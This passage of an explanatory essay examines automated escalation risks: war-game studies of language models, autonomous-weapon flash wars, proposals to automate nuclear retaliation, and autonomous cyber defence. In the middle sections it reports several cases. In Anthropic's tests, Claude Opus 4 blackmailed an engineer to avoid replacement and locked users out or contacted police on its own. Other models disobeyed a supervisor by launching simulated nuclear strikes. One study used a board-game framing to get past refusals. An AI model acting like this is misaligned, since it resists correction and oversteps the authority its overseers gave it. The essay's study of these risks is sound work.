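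A machine could move from pre-emption to prevention just by looking further ahead. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of attacking in any given year, and the threshold for a first strike is 50%. A system that considers only the coming year would not strike. But the chance of at least one attack over 20 years is 64%, so a system that considers all 20 years would strike today.

This calculation leaves out most of what governments do with 20 years. They can negotiate, build defences, or wait for the rival's leader to die, as happened with several of the Soviet leaders behind RYAN. The forecast is also less reliable the further ahead it extends. A system with a long horizon should therefore put more value on waiting, but it will do so only if someone has included these alternatives among its options.

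### The first war games with language models

Schelling's players know how much they would lose in each outcome and calculate whether to strike. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, has no such figures unless somebody supplies them. Its training text includes a lot of Cold War strategy and fiction, so researchers have to test what it would do.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports an influential early test. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), in each run a single model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. The worst was a version of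 GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training to produce answers that people rate highly.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation in Rivera's games and that violent actions were rare outliers. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, in which some of 12 later models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

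Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but their answers could be more aggressive and changed with details of the scenario. Their answers did not differ significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how particular people will act. The models in both 2024 studies are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

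### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both actions took effect at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that escalated them by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

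Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use against military targets, featured in 95% of the games. That figure seems to include every action at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher options were only threats, so the true share may be slightly lower. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated the less extreme actions it had chosen. Claude never reached it, but threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games.

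The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. They did sometimes reduce the level of violence, but opponents responded more mildly to only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

In one scenario, which closely resembles Schelling's model, the players were told that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act meant "certain destruction". In Schelling's terms, the instructions made *b* enormous, *a* small and *p* high. In one game, Gemini accepted these premises, reasoned that it was losing its chance to act first, and chose all-out war on the fourth turn.

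Claude received the same warning in a game against Gemini. It noted that its military intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on the warning might cause the attack it was trying to prevent. Its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions. On the fourth turn it recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated again. Claude won the game, even though the instructions had said that hesitation would lead to destruction. The game shows that a model can question a prediction instead of just acting on it, but a single game can't show that Claude would always be this careful.

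Payne tested something closer to prevention with scenarios about a rising power and a declining one. In all of these games, the models produced arguments for acting before an opportunity closed or the balance shifted. These arguments may not reflect a spontaneous preference for preventive war, because Claude attributed to its instructions the idea that the opportunity might not come again.

### Do the games reward drama?

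Payne's scoring favoured the more aggressive player. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Making a concession would usually have meant losing territory, so the absence of concessions is weaker evidence about the models' inclinations than it first appears. No people played the same game, so we don't know how often they would have conceded.

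In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four it played against the other models. When the side with more territory at a fixed turn would win, it used much more extreme actions and won six games out of eight. Real crises rarely have a final turn after which nothing matters, but a system whose instructions contain a deadline might behave as though its crisis did.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) removed the scoring. They gave eight models single questions based on 76 crisis scenarios, along with others about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and asked every version of each question five times. Each crisis question offered five answers, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common,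 at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95% comes from counting games instead of individual answers. Payne's average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one. A model that avoids nuclear weapons 98 times out of 100 is still dangerous if it makes decisions continuously. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the deadlines, the different models, or responding to an opponent who has already escalated.

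Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer, since the most consistent one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often.

### How much depends on the wording

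In the same study, researchers added two sentences to a scenario, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect. The share averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

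*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about Greenland's sovereignty in which framing the scenario around coercion raised the escalation rate across eight models from 10.7% to 28.6%.

Whether a model is run in English or Japanese can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its rival with nuclear weapons. The rival had none and could not retaliate, and launching always won the game. In one scenario, the country was certain to win even without launching. GPT-5.2 still recommended a launch in all 30 English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs.

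Sonnet's launch rate in this scenario rose from 40% to 93% when an instruction to reason in English was added to the English prompt. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear weapons. Models often wrote about moral duty in their Japanese answers, although the prompt never mentioned morality. Touchent's explanation is plausible but hard to test without access to the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

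The test presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. It left out civilians and every other downside of launching. A high launch rate therefore shows that a model can follow a game's logic to a terrible conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence that the same model would recommend a real strike. The result still matters to anyone planning to use a model in war games, because officers may learn from those games what counts as normal advice.

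### Lowering the escalation

If a few sentences can make a model more aggressive, other sentences should be able to make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter reran a version of Rivera's war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to see whether users without technical skills could reduce escalation. They ran ten games for each change they tested and scored actions from −2 for peace talks or disarmament up to 60 for a nuclear attack.

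One change lowered the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The other added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to balance its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
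| Asked to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation reduced the average by only 8%. Asking the model to write down its own thoughts about de-escalation worked much better. Each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game in the unchanged games, or about six in total across eight countries and ten games, compared with none in the games that used the de-escalation prompt.

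Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that the levels of escalation in earlier studies depended partly on settings that anyone can change. But escalation increased over the 14 days even with the better settings. They tested only one small model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that did nothing in response to a real invasion would have scored very well.

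The ease of the fix is also a reason for caution, because an adversary or a careless or worried official could add 50 words that push the model the other way. Lower temperature makes answers more predictable, which helps people test a system beforehand, but a predictable model can also make the same mistake every time.

### Who has given a model the authority to act?

Most of the fictional machines control weapons, but no state has publicly given a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions. These statements are hard for other countries to verify, but they are still a strong objection to treating any of the war games as a forecast, because a launch recommendation in a test has no effect unless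 somebody or something carries it out.

Even when people make the final decision, a model could still influence it by limiting the options they consider. An official with seven minutes to decide may see only a summary and three options, all written by a model. If one option is a nuclear threat that the model happened to produce on that run, the official has no way of knowing that another run would have suggested negotiations. The war games are more relevant to this kind of advice than to automatic launch, but testing officials and models together would provide better evidence.

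Companies already let models send emails and run commands, and developers have tested what models do with that access. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, found emails saying that a newer model would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. In other tests, when it inferred that its users were committing serious wrongdoing, it sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. A month later, Anthropic reported that models from several other developers also used blackmail in similar tests.

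These tests were highly artificial. Anthropic had placed the compromising emails where the model would find them and had designed the blackmail scenario so that the model had almost no options except blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, Claude Opus 4 tended to email pleas to the people making the decision. The model acted most boldly against wrongdoing after it was instructed to take initiative. In the tests, it had a broad goal and the means to act, but nobody it could usefully appeal to. At the time, Anthropic said it had seen no such blackmail in real use.

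## Could autonomous weapons start a war before commanders can act?

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Armed forces already use such weapons, most of which shoot down incoming missiles, but they are much simpler than language models. A flash war is a hypothetical armed conflict that interacting automated systems start or widen before commanders can intervene.

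Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warned of a flash war in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report from the Washington think tank CNAS. He applied the lesson of the 2010 flash crash to war, where no regulator can call "time out".

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how a flash war might begin. In a severe political crisis, two rivals have placed swarms of cooperating drones close to each other. If the control software detects signs of an attack, it has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back before the drones are lost. Sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other swarm, or a simple malfunction could set off the shooting.

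This scenario requires two forces to be close together with permission to fire on signs of an attack, their software to interact in ways nobody has tested, and the fighting to grow faster than orders can arrive. Even then, the fighting becomes a war only if the leaders on both sides treat it as one.

### Forces close together

A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres in ten seconds, which is too little time for a telephone call. It needs about 17 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, so there is time to call when the drone is that far away.

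Uncrewed machines make such encounters more likely because they can wait in places where commanders would hesitate to keep people. Scharre gives several examples in *Army of None* (2018), a talk published by Carnegie Council. Israel has used an armed robotic vehicle to patrol the Gaza border. The US Navy built an uncrewed ship, Sea Hunter, to follow enemy submarines. The Israeli Harpy drone can search a wide area for up to two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds.

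But small drones soon run out of power and ammunition. Altmann and Sauer expect the smallest to carry a few hundred grams at most. If two swarms of 100 such drones destroyed each other, the owners would lose 200 cheap machines, and perhaps nobody would be hurt. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article about nuclear stability, the political scientist James Johnson (2020) writes that drones with enough range to cross oceans are currently too slow to trail submarines.

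The drones' limited range matters less if a larger aircraft or ship carries them most of the way, as US Navy jets have done with tiny Perdix drones. The amount of explosive also matters less if the target is a radar antenna or a missile launcher. Johnson worries that a state with few nuclear weapons might see drones near its launchers as the start of an attempt to disarm it, and feel it had to use the weapons or lose them. He thinks the belief that drones could disarm a state would be destabilising even if they could not.

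Small drones have limited range and ammunition, so most clashes between them will probably end on their own. Those limits are much less reassuring when the drones are near something a government would fight a war over.

### Permission to fire

Somebody has to decide in advance what an uncrewed vehicle may do if an enemy jams its radio link. CNAS sorts the possible rules into three groups.

| Rule after losing contact | Attack targets that people have already chosen | Use deadly force in self-defence | Attack new targets that it finds |
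|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | yes | no, only jamming or other non-lethal measures | no |
| Fail-dangerous | yes | yes, within limits | no |
| Fail-deadly | yes | yes | yes |

States can choose the first rule, and two fail-safe swarms that misread each other would at worst jam each other's radios. States also have good reason to choose it, because commanders want to decide when a conflict escalates. Johnson agrees that in theory this should make commanders oppose delegating too much to machines. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore the larger process in which people plan and control the use of force. It concludes that the risks people fear are actually low, but it measures them by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, which are little guide to escalation between states.

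Even very fast defences can leave time for a person to approve their use. The US Army's C-RAM gun protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds, which arrive within seconds. Its software finds the incoming round, aims the gun and prevents it from firing near friendly aircraft, but a person presses a button to authorise each engagement. CNAS compares this person to a circuit breaker, because one mistaken shot does not automatically lead to the next.

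This control is hardest to keep in the situation that Altmann and Sauer describe. At least 30 countries have similar defences with a mode that fires without approval, mainly because a large attack could overwhelm the crew. Ships don't normally use this mode in peacetime, but a nervous captain is most likely to turn it on in a crisis. Competition between countries adds to the pressure. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare, but that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider.

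A flash war can also start without anyone choosing the fail-deadly rule. Suppose both swarms may fire only in self-defence, and one mistakes sun glint for a rocket and fires. Every later shot by either side is then a correct response to a real attack, much as a false alarm leads to real precautions in Bracken's loop.

A better rule might have a drone wait until it has been hit before firing, since it has no crew on board and so lacks a frightened soldier's strong reason to shoot first. In Schelling's terms, the owner loses so little by being struck first that shooting early hardly helps. Supporters of autonomous weapons emphasise this advantage, but it shrinks if the owner expects the first volley to destroy the whole swarm and decide the battle. This is why Altmann and Sauer stress the pressure to use the weapons or lose them.

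### Software that nobody has tested together

Each side can test its swarm against copies of itself and against guesses about the enemy, but not against the enemy's real software, because no state would hand that over. Altmann and Sauer conclude that the interaction of two fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable. They cite the Amazon book and the flash crash as evidence that runaway interactions between programs already occur.

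Two untested swarms would not necessarily escalate, however, even if their interaction is unpredictable. Their loop gain might be 1.4, but it might also be 0.4, in which case the shooting would die out. The book and the crash are famous because they went wrong, while trading programs that have never been tested together interact every day, mostly without causing trouble. We don't know how often two swarms would escalate, because nobody has measured how many such pairs have a gain above 1.

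But even a few bad interactions might be enough to get armed forces into trouble. As with Patriot in 2003, even a very rare error becomes likely over millions of encounters. CNAS adds that the errors may happen all at once, because every copy of a program can make the same mistake in the same conditions, while thousands of soldiers would be very unlikely to do so.

A third country or a terrorist group might also deliberately provoke two rivals' swarms into shooting at each other. Making the software less predictable would protect against this, but would also make it harder for each rival to avoid setting off the other's swarm by accident.

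Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, considers the more hopeful possibility that both sides may act more cautiously in a crisis if neither knows what the other's machines will do. He doubts that this is reliable, since a state would struggle to demonstrate such a posture before the crisis began. Software built to pursue an advantage might also misclassify an attempt to de-escalate as preparation for an attack. Both effects seem plausible, and there has been no real crisis between such machines to show which is stronger.

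### Faster than orders can arrive

Scharre reports in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that some Chinese military academics have written about a coming "battlefield singularity", when combat would become too fast for human decisions. Johnson likewise warns that commanders could lose control over how a war starts, proceeds and ends.

Scharre himself raised the best objection to this premise. Answering a question after his Carnegie Council talk, he said that a physical flash war was "probably not that plausible". Robots on land, at sea or in the air have to obey the laws of physics, so most of their interactions would happen slowly enough for people to begin to react. He was more worried about computer networks, where thousands of interactions can happen in milliseconds.

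Distance can give commanders time to act, as it did when Iran attacked Israel in April 2024. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles, and the drones took hours to reach Israel. Israel and its partners had time to prepare and shot down nearly all of the weapons. The Israeli government then took several days to decide on a limited response, and the speed of the air defences did not force it to respond sooner.

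Travel time protects people less if the swarms are already in place. Suppose 50 pairs of opposing swarms are spread along a border, and each side's network tells all its swarms to expect an attack as soon as one of them comes under fire. A single clash could become 50 within seconds, even though no drone travels more than a few hundred metres. The fighting would still need aircraft, missiles or ships to spread much further, and these take minutes or hours. So a fast local battle is much easier to imagine than a fast war. Commanders could prevent the jump from one clash to 50 by letting the network share warnings but not permission to fire.

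Automation can also slow a crisis down. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that many uses of automation could make nuclear forces more reliable and give leaders more time. For example, suppose a missile will land in ten minutes and officers need six minutes to put the evidence together, which leaves the president four minutes to decide. If software did the same work in one minute, the president would have nine minutes.

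A rival could take those minutes away again by deploying a missile that arrives in five minutes. The president would be back to four minutes, and would now rely on software to have even that long. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that badly designed automation could make a warning system harder to understand and lead to automation bias. The benefit depends on whether leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning.

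*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a later article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes much the same point about faster warning but also identifies a risk from speed in conventional combat. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may decide to launch its nuclear weapons on warning, or give junior commanders authority to use them. Fast weapons could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if they aren't connected to any nuclear weapon.

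### When one machine shoots another

A war also needs people willing to fight it, and leaders may decide that losing a machine is not worth a war. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike with ten minutes to go because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to losing an uncrewed aircraft.

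China and the United States settled a smaller incident just as calmly. A Chinese crew took an American underwater drone out of the South China Sea. When the United States protested, China returned the drone and, according to Scharre, said a low-ranking person had acted without permission. Scharre imagines the same encounter between a Chinese robot and an American one programmed to shoot anything that tries to grab it. The two machines might destroy each other, but the governments could still apologise and replace them.

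An apology works only if the other side believes it. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without knowing that it is crossing the other side's red line. After a clash between swarms, each government would have to work out whether the other's machines had malfunctioned, followed a badly chosen rule or carried out a deliberate attack. A government that had wanted to test its rival's defences could also blame its software. The clash would be harder to forgive if the swarms had sunk a ship with 200 sailors.

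The lack of human losses can have the opposite effect over a longer period. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a conflict. They expect this to make small conflicts more common between equally strong rivals, and these can grow into larger ones. Suppose that ten clashes between crewed forces each have a 4% chance of leading to a war, for an average of 0.4 wars. If uncrewed forces halve that chance but make clashes three times as common, the average rises to 0.6. These invented figures show how wars could become more common even if leaders are right to treat each clash as minor.

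This slower route is easier to believe than the flash war because it requires only that politicians take more risks when fewer of their own people may die. It doesn't depend on split-second reactions or on commanders being unable to intervene.

### RAND's war game

One of the few attempts to simulate this danger is the wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. Players fought an imaginary future conflict in East Asia involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. Both sides had many uncrewed systems and could choose how much the machines would do without human approval.

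The players put machines on more autonomous settings to signal their determination, much as a government might raise an alert level. In at least one case, systems on an autonomous setting used force in a situation that the players had not anticipated and did not want to meet with force. Wong and colleagues counted this as inadvertent escalation and attributed it to the speed of the systems.

They also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, since attacking people is a bigger step than attacking machines. They thought machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate. A captain who slows down or turns away may be offering a way out of a crisis, but software that scores only speed and distance could miss the offer.

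The game was useful for finding problems, but a single exploratory game can't establish how likely they are, and another group of players might have chosen different settings. It shows that experienced people could delegate authority and regret it. The machines' behaviour was an assumption, because people around a table can't act in milliseconds and somebody had to decide what the imaginary machines would do.

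The most interesting result is the use of autonomy as a signal. A government may want its rival to see that it has given up some control, which gives it a reason to remove human checks that has nothing to do with winning a battle.

### The case for a dead hand

Schelling explained why giving up control can help in a confrontation. If two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A nuclear threat is similarly hard to believe, because carrying it out might destroy the country that made it. An enemy who doubts that a president would do this might be more afraid of a machine that would do it automatically.

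In the best-known recent proposal for automating nuclear retaliation, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president too few minutes to respond. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published on the defence website War on the Rocks in August 2019, suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system that could detect an attack, decide on a response based on choices leaders had made in advance, and direct the nuclear forces.

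Their argument has some merit. American submarines would probably survive a surprise attack, but the headquarters that send their orders might not, a weakness Blair warned of in command systems generally. An automatic response would give an enemy less reason to try such an attack. But Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built out of the same fear, was meant to wait for nuclear explosions and left the final step to a crew. A system that acted on signs of an incoming attack would have to judge correctly without either check.

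Luke O'Brien quickly responded on the same website, arguing that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre, said in September 2019 that he strongly supported military AI but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

The practical objections are strong. Wiener's point about training still applies, since developers would have to rely on simulated attacks, as the *Texas National Security Review* article also notes. A false-launch risk of one in a thousand each year would add up to almost 5% over 50 years. Other ways to make sure that orders get through include more backup command posts, better links to submarines and authority for named officers to act if the president is dead. These have their own risks, but they leave a person to notice that an attack makes no sense.

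### Do automated threats work?

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the steering-wheel argument in *Out of the Loop* (2025), using survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and made a nuclear threat. Some read about an automated launch system, and others read about a threat that humans would carry out or that was less specific.

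Automated threats could seem more credible and make participants more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend the method, which they describe as extremely dangerous because a threat that people can't take back also raises the risk of a nuclear war that nobody wants. Their result matters mainly because it suggests that a reckless government might benefit from making such threats.

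Whether the effect would survive a real crisis is less clear. The participants learned about the automation from the survey, while a government would have to convince a suspicious rival that its system existed and had no hidden off switch. Showing the rival how the system worked might help the rival disable or deceive it. The experiments also tested a threat from only one side. If both sides gave up control over their responses, neither could back down.

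Governments that already feel safe have little reason to take this risk. Horowitz and colleagues expected automation to appeal most to the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate. The *Texas National Security Review* article suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted than countries with secure forces. If this is right, helping a rival feel confident about its weapons could do more to keep people in the loop than matching its every technical improvement.

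### What armed forces use now

The automatic modes on ships and bases have been in service for decades and work under narrow conditions. The Phalanx gun, for instance, fires only at objects whose speed, altitude and radar signature match its criteria. These systems usually protect places with people in them, so the crew can cut the power if the software fails. An operator supervising a distant drone has only a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

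Weapons that search for their own targets are rarer. Israel has sold one, the Harpy, to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. In the 1980s, the US Navy had a missile that could fly beyond the horizon and look for Soviet ships, but withdrew it in the 1990s. Navy officers told Scharre that crews had seen little sense in firing an expensive missile when they did not know where the ships were. Much of that objection does not apply to a drone that can return if it finds no target.

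The war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards more autonomy, mainly because they jam each other's radio links. Many drones can now stay on a target through the last part of the flight after losing contact, but a person has usually picked the target first. After Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones in June 2025, its security service said that some could use AI to continue along a planned route if they lost their signal. That year, Ukrainian military intelligence also described a Russian drone that it said could find and choose targets by itself. That claim comes from Russia's enemy, and people can't tell from a drone's hardware how its operators used it.

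Missile defence may need even more automation. The American Golden Dome programme, which President Trump announced in 2025, includes plans for interceptors in orbit that would destroy missiles shortly after launch. A long-range missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes, so software would have to do most of the detecting and aiming before officials could discuss the launch. A mistake would be more serious than a false alarm on a screen, because the system might shoot down another country's satellite launcher.

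Command software, such as the version of the Maven system that NATO bought in 2025, mostly speeds up human decisions. It doesn't fire weapons, but it could still make a crisis move faster if each side's officers felt they had to keep up with the other's.

### Has it ever happened?

No publicly documented clash between autonomous weapons has started or widened a war before commanders could intervene. The closest events lack an essential part of this scenario. For example, when an American pilot fired at a Patriot radar in 2003, a person decided to shoot, both sides belonged to the same coalition, and the exchange ended there.

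The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better recent comparison, because two nuclear-armed states used large numbers of drones against each other for the first time. Over four days, it escalated from Indian strikes on what India called terrorist camps to attacks on both countries' air bases, before the two governments agreed to a ceasefire. As far as public accounts show, political and military leaders chose the main steps and had time to stop the escalation.

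This record is fairly good evidence that drones alone do not cause a flash war. It is weaker evidence about two highly autonomous swarms, because armed forces have hardly ever placed such swarms opposite each other. Decades of experience with automatic ship defences don't provide that evidence either. A Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile doesn't make an enemy's Phalanx fire, so even a long record of safe use wouldn't test the loop that Altmann and Sauer fear.

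## What goes wrong when computer defences act on their own?

Paul Scharre worried more about computer networks than about physical battlefields, and networks are also where organisations already let software act without asking.

Modern defences, like the one that isolated the accountant's laptop, combine sensors, a scoring model and containment software. The containment software can isolate a device, disable an account so that a stolen password stops working, or block all traffic from an address. Some of these actions do much more damage than others when the alarm is false. Isolating a laptop stops one person from working. Disabling an account that forty programs use to log in stops all forty, and blocking one address can shut out thousands of mobile-phone customers who share it.

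ITPro's *How important is it to balance AI, automation, and human-in-the-loop* reports that a company's security centre may receive tens or hundreds of thousands of alerts a day. Rules and models deal with most and leave a few dozen for a person. An analyst can settle some of these in ways that software struggles with, such as by phoning a colleague to ask whether she really is logging in from abroad.

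Companies are most willing to let software contain attacks that it recognises. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Gonen Fink of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that responses to known threats could become fully automatic, but that some customers hesitated to let software decide about unknown ones. Companies also often require approval for new patches and actions that could disrupt the business. Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the security startup Permiso, explained that if "you take down the CEO's email, you're worried about getting fired".

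Customers have good reason to hesitate before letting security software act on its own. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake an essential Windows XP file for a virus and quarantine it. Many computers lost their network connection or kept restarting. A person looking at the alerts would probably have questioned them, because every computer in the building was reporting the same virus in the same minute.

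### The argument for not waiting

A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes a strong case for removing human approval from some network defences. AI can shorten the time needed to notice an attack and work out a response, but not the time a person takes to decide. Suppose an investigation takes 50 minutes and approval takes ten. If software cuts the investigation to one minute, approval takes up ten of the remaining 11 minutes. The review that once seemed prudent may then become "the step that ensures we lose", because an attacker who needs nobody's approval has no such delay.

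The article applies this only to a narrow class of decisions. It distinguishes an automatic patch on an isolated system from an automatic lethal strike, and calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. It also acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to trust most autonomous defence systems.

With those limits, the argument is convincing for an ordinary laptop, which staff can reconnect with one click, but much less convincing for a server that all of a hospital's intensive-care monitors depend on.

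### Checking the speed figures

The article takes its figures from the Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks how soon people can exploit a software flaw after it becomes public. The average time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The site forecasts one minute by 2028. Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the site, according to OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*.

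*Zero Day Clock* (jericho.blog, 2026), written by someone who works on a competing database, is favourable to the project but reports serious problems with it. The site counts the days until the first confirmed attack in one place and the days until an exploit is available in another, and those dates can be very different. It also starts counting when an official catalogue lists the flaw, which may be well after the flaw became public. Suppose a flaw becomes public on 1 March, attackers first use it on 10 March, and the catalogue lists it on 15 March. The real wait was nine days, but the site would record an attack five days before disclosure. For 2024, the site counted 320 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, while the competing database counted 89.

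The forecast is even less certain. The blogger cites a fall from 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years. An exponential curve through those points would not reach one minute until about 2036, so the forecast of 2028 depends on the steep drop in the last few years. Those years may also look worse than they are, because flaws made public in 2026 that take two years to be exploited cannot be in the data yet.

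The general direction is probably right. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* cites separate estimates by Google's security researchers that the average time from patch to attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in 2025. The negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available. Where that happened, approving patches faster would not have helped.

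Containment depends instead on how fast intruders move once they are inside. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells automated defences, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first machine to a second. It calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest took 27 seconds, and only an automatic response could stop an intruder that quick. The analyst on call at two in the morning needs about 11 minutes to wake up and investigate, so she would stop the average intruder in time if she could isolate the machine herself, but not if she had to reach a manager first.

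*M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports an even shorter time (Kutscher, 2026). The median time for one criminal group to hand over access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software itself. Help Net Security adds that such hand-overs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations. In one of them, about 70 minutes passed before the second group began working in the network by hand.

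Intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not see 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that most intrusions still succeeded because of ordinary human and systemic failures.

Seconds therefore matter in some attacks, but many defenders had two weeks to act and didn't know they needed to. Removing the approval step would have saved them only minutes. The companies behind these figures all sell security products or services. Their data still deserves consideration, but their commercial interest may help explain why the 27 seconds get more attention than the 14 days.

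### Why rivals give up their checks

Attackers risk less than defenders do when they remove human checks, because a criminal loses little if a program breaks something on a victim's network. A company that wrongly disconnects its own payment system suffers the damage itself. Defenders therefore shouldn't give up every check just because attackers have none.

Two rivals with similar systems, such as two trading firms or two armies, face more equal pressure. Suppose the faster side gains 3 and the slower side loses 3, while neither gains anything if they are equally fast. Removing the human check makes a system faster, but its owner loses 1 on average to accidents. An owner who removes the check then gains 2 if the rival keeps it and loses 1 if the rival removes it too. An owner who keeps the check gains nothing if the rival also keeps it and loses 3 if the rival removes it.

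| | Rival keeps its check | Rival removes its check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps the check | 0 | −3 |
| Owner removes the check | 2 | −1 |

Whatever the rival does, an owner is 2 points better off without the check. So both owners remove it, and each ends up with −1 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if both owners fully understand the risk and would prefer that both checks stay in place.

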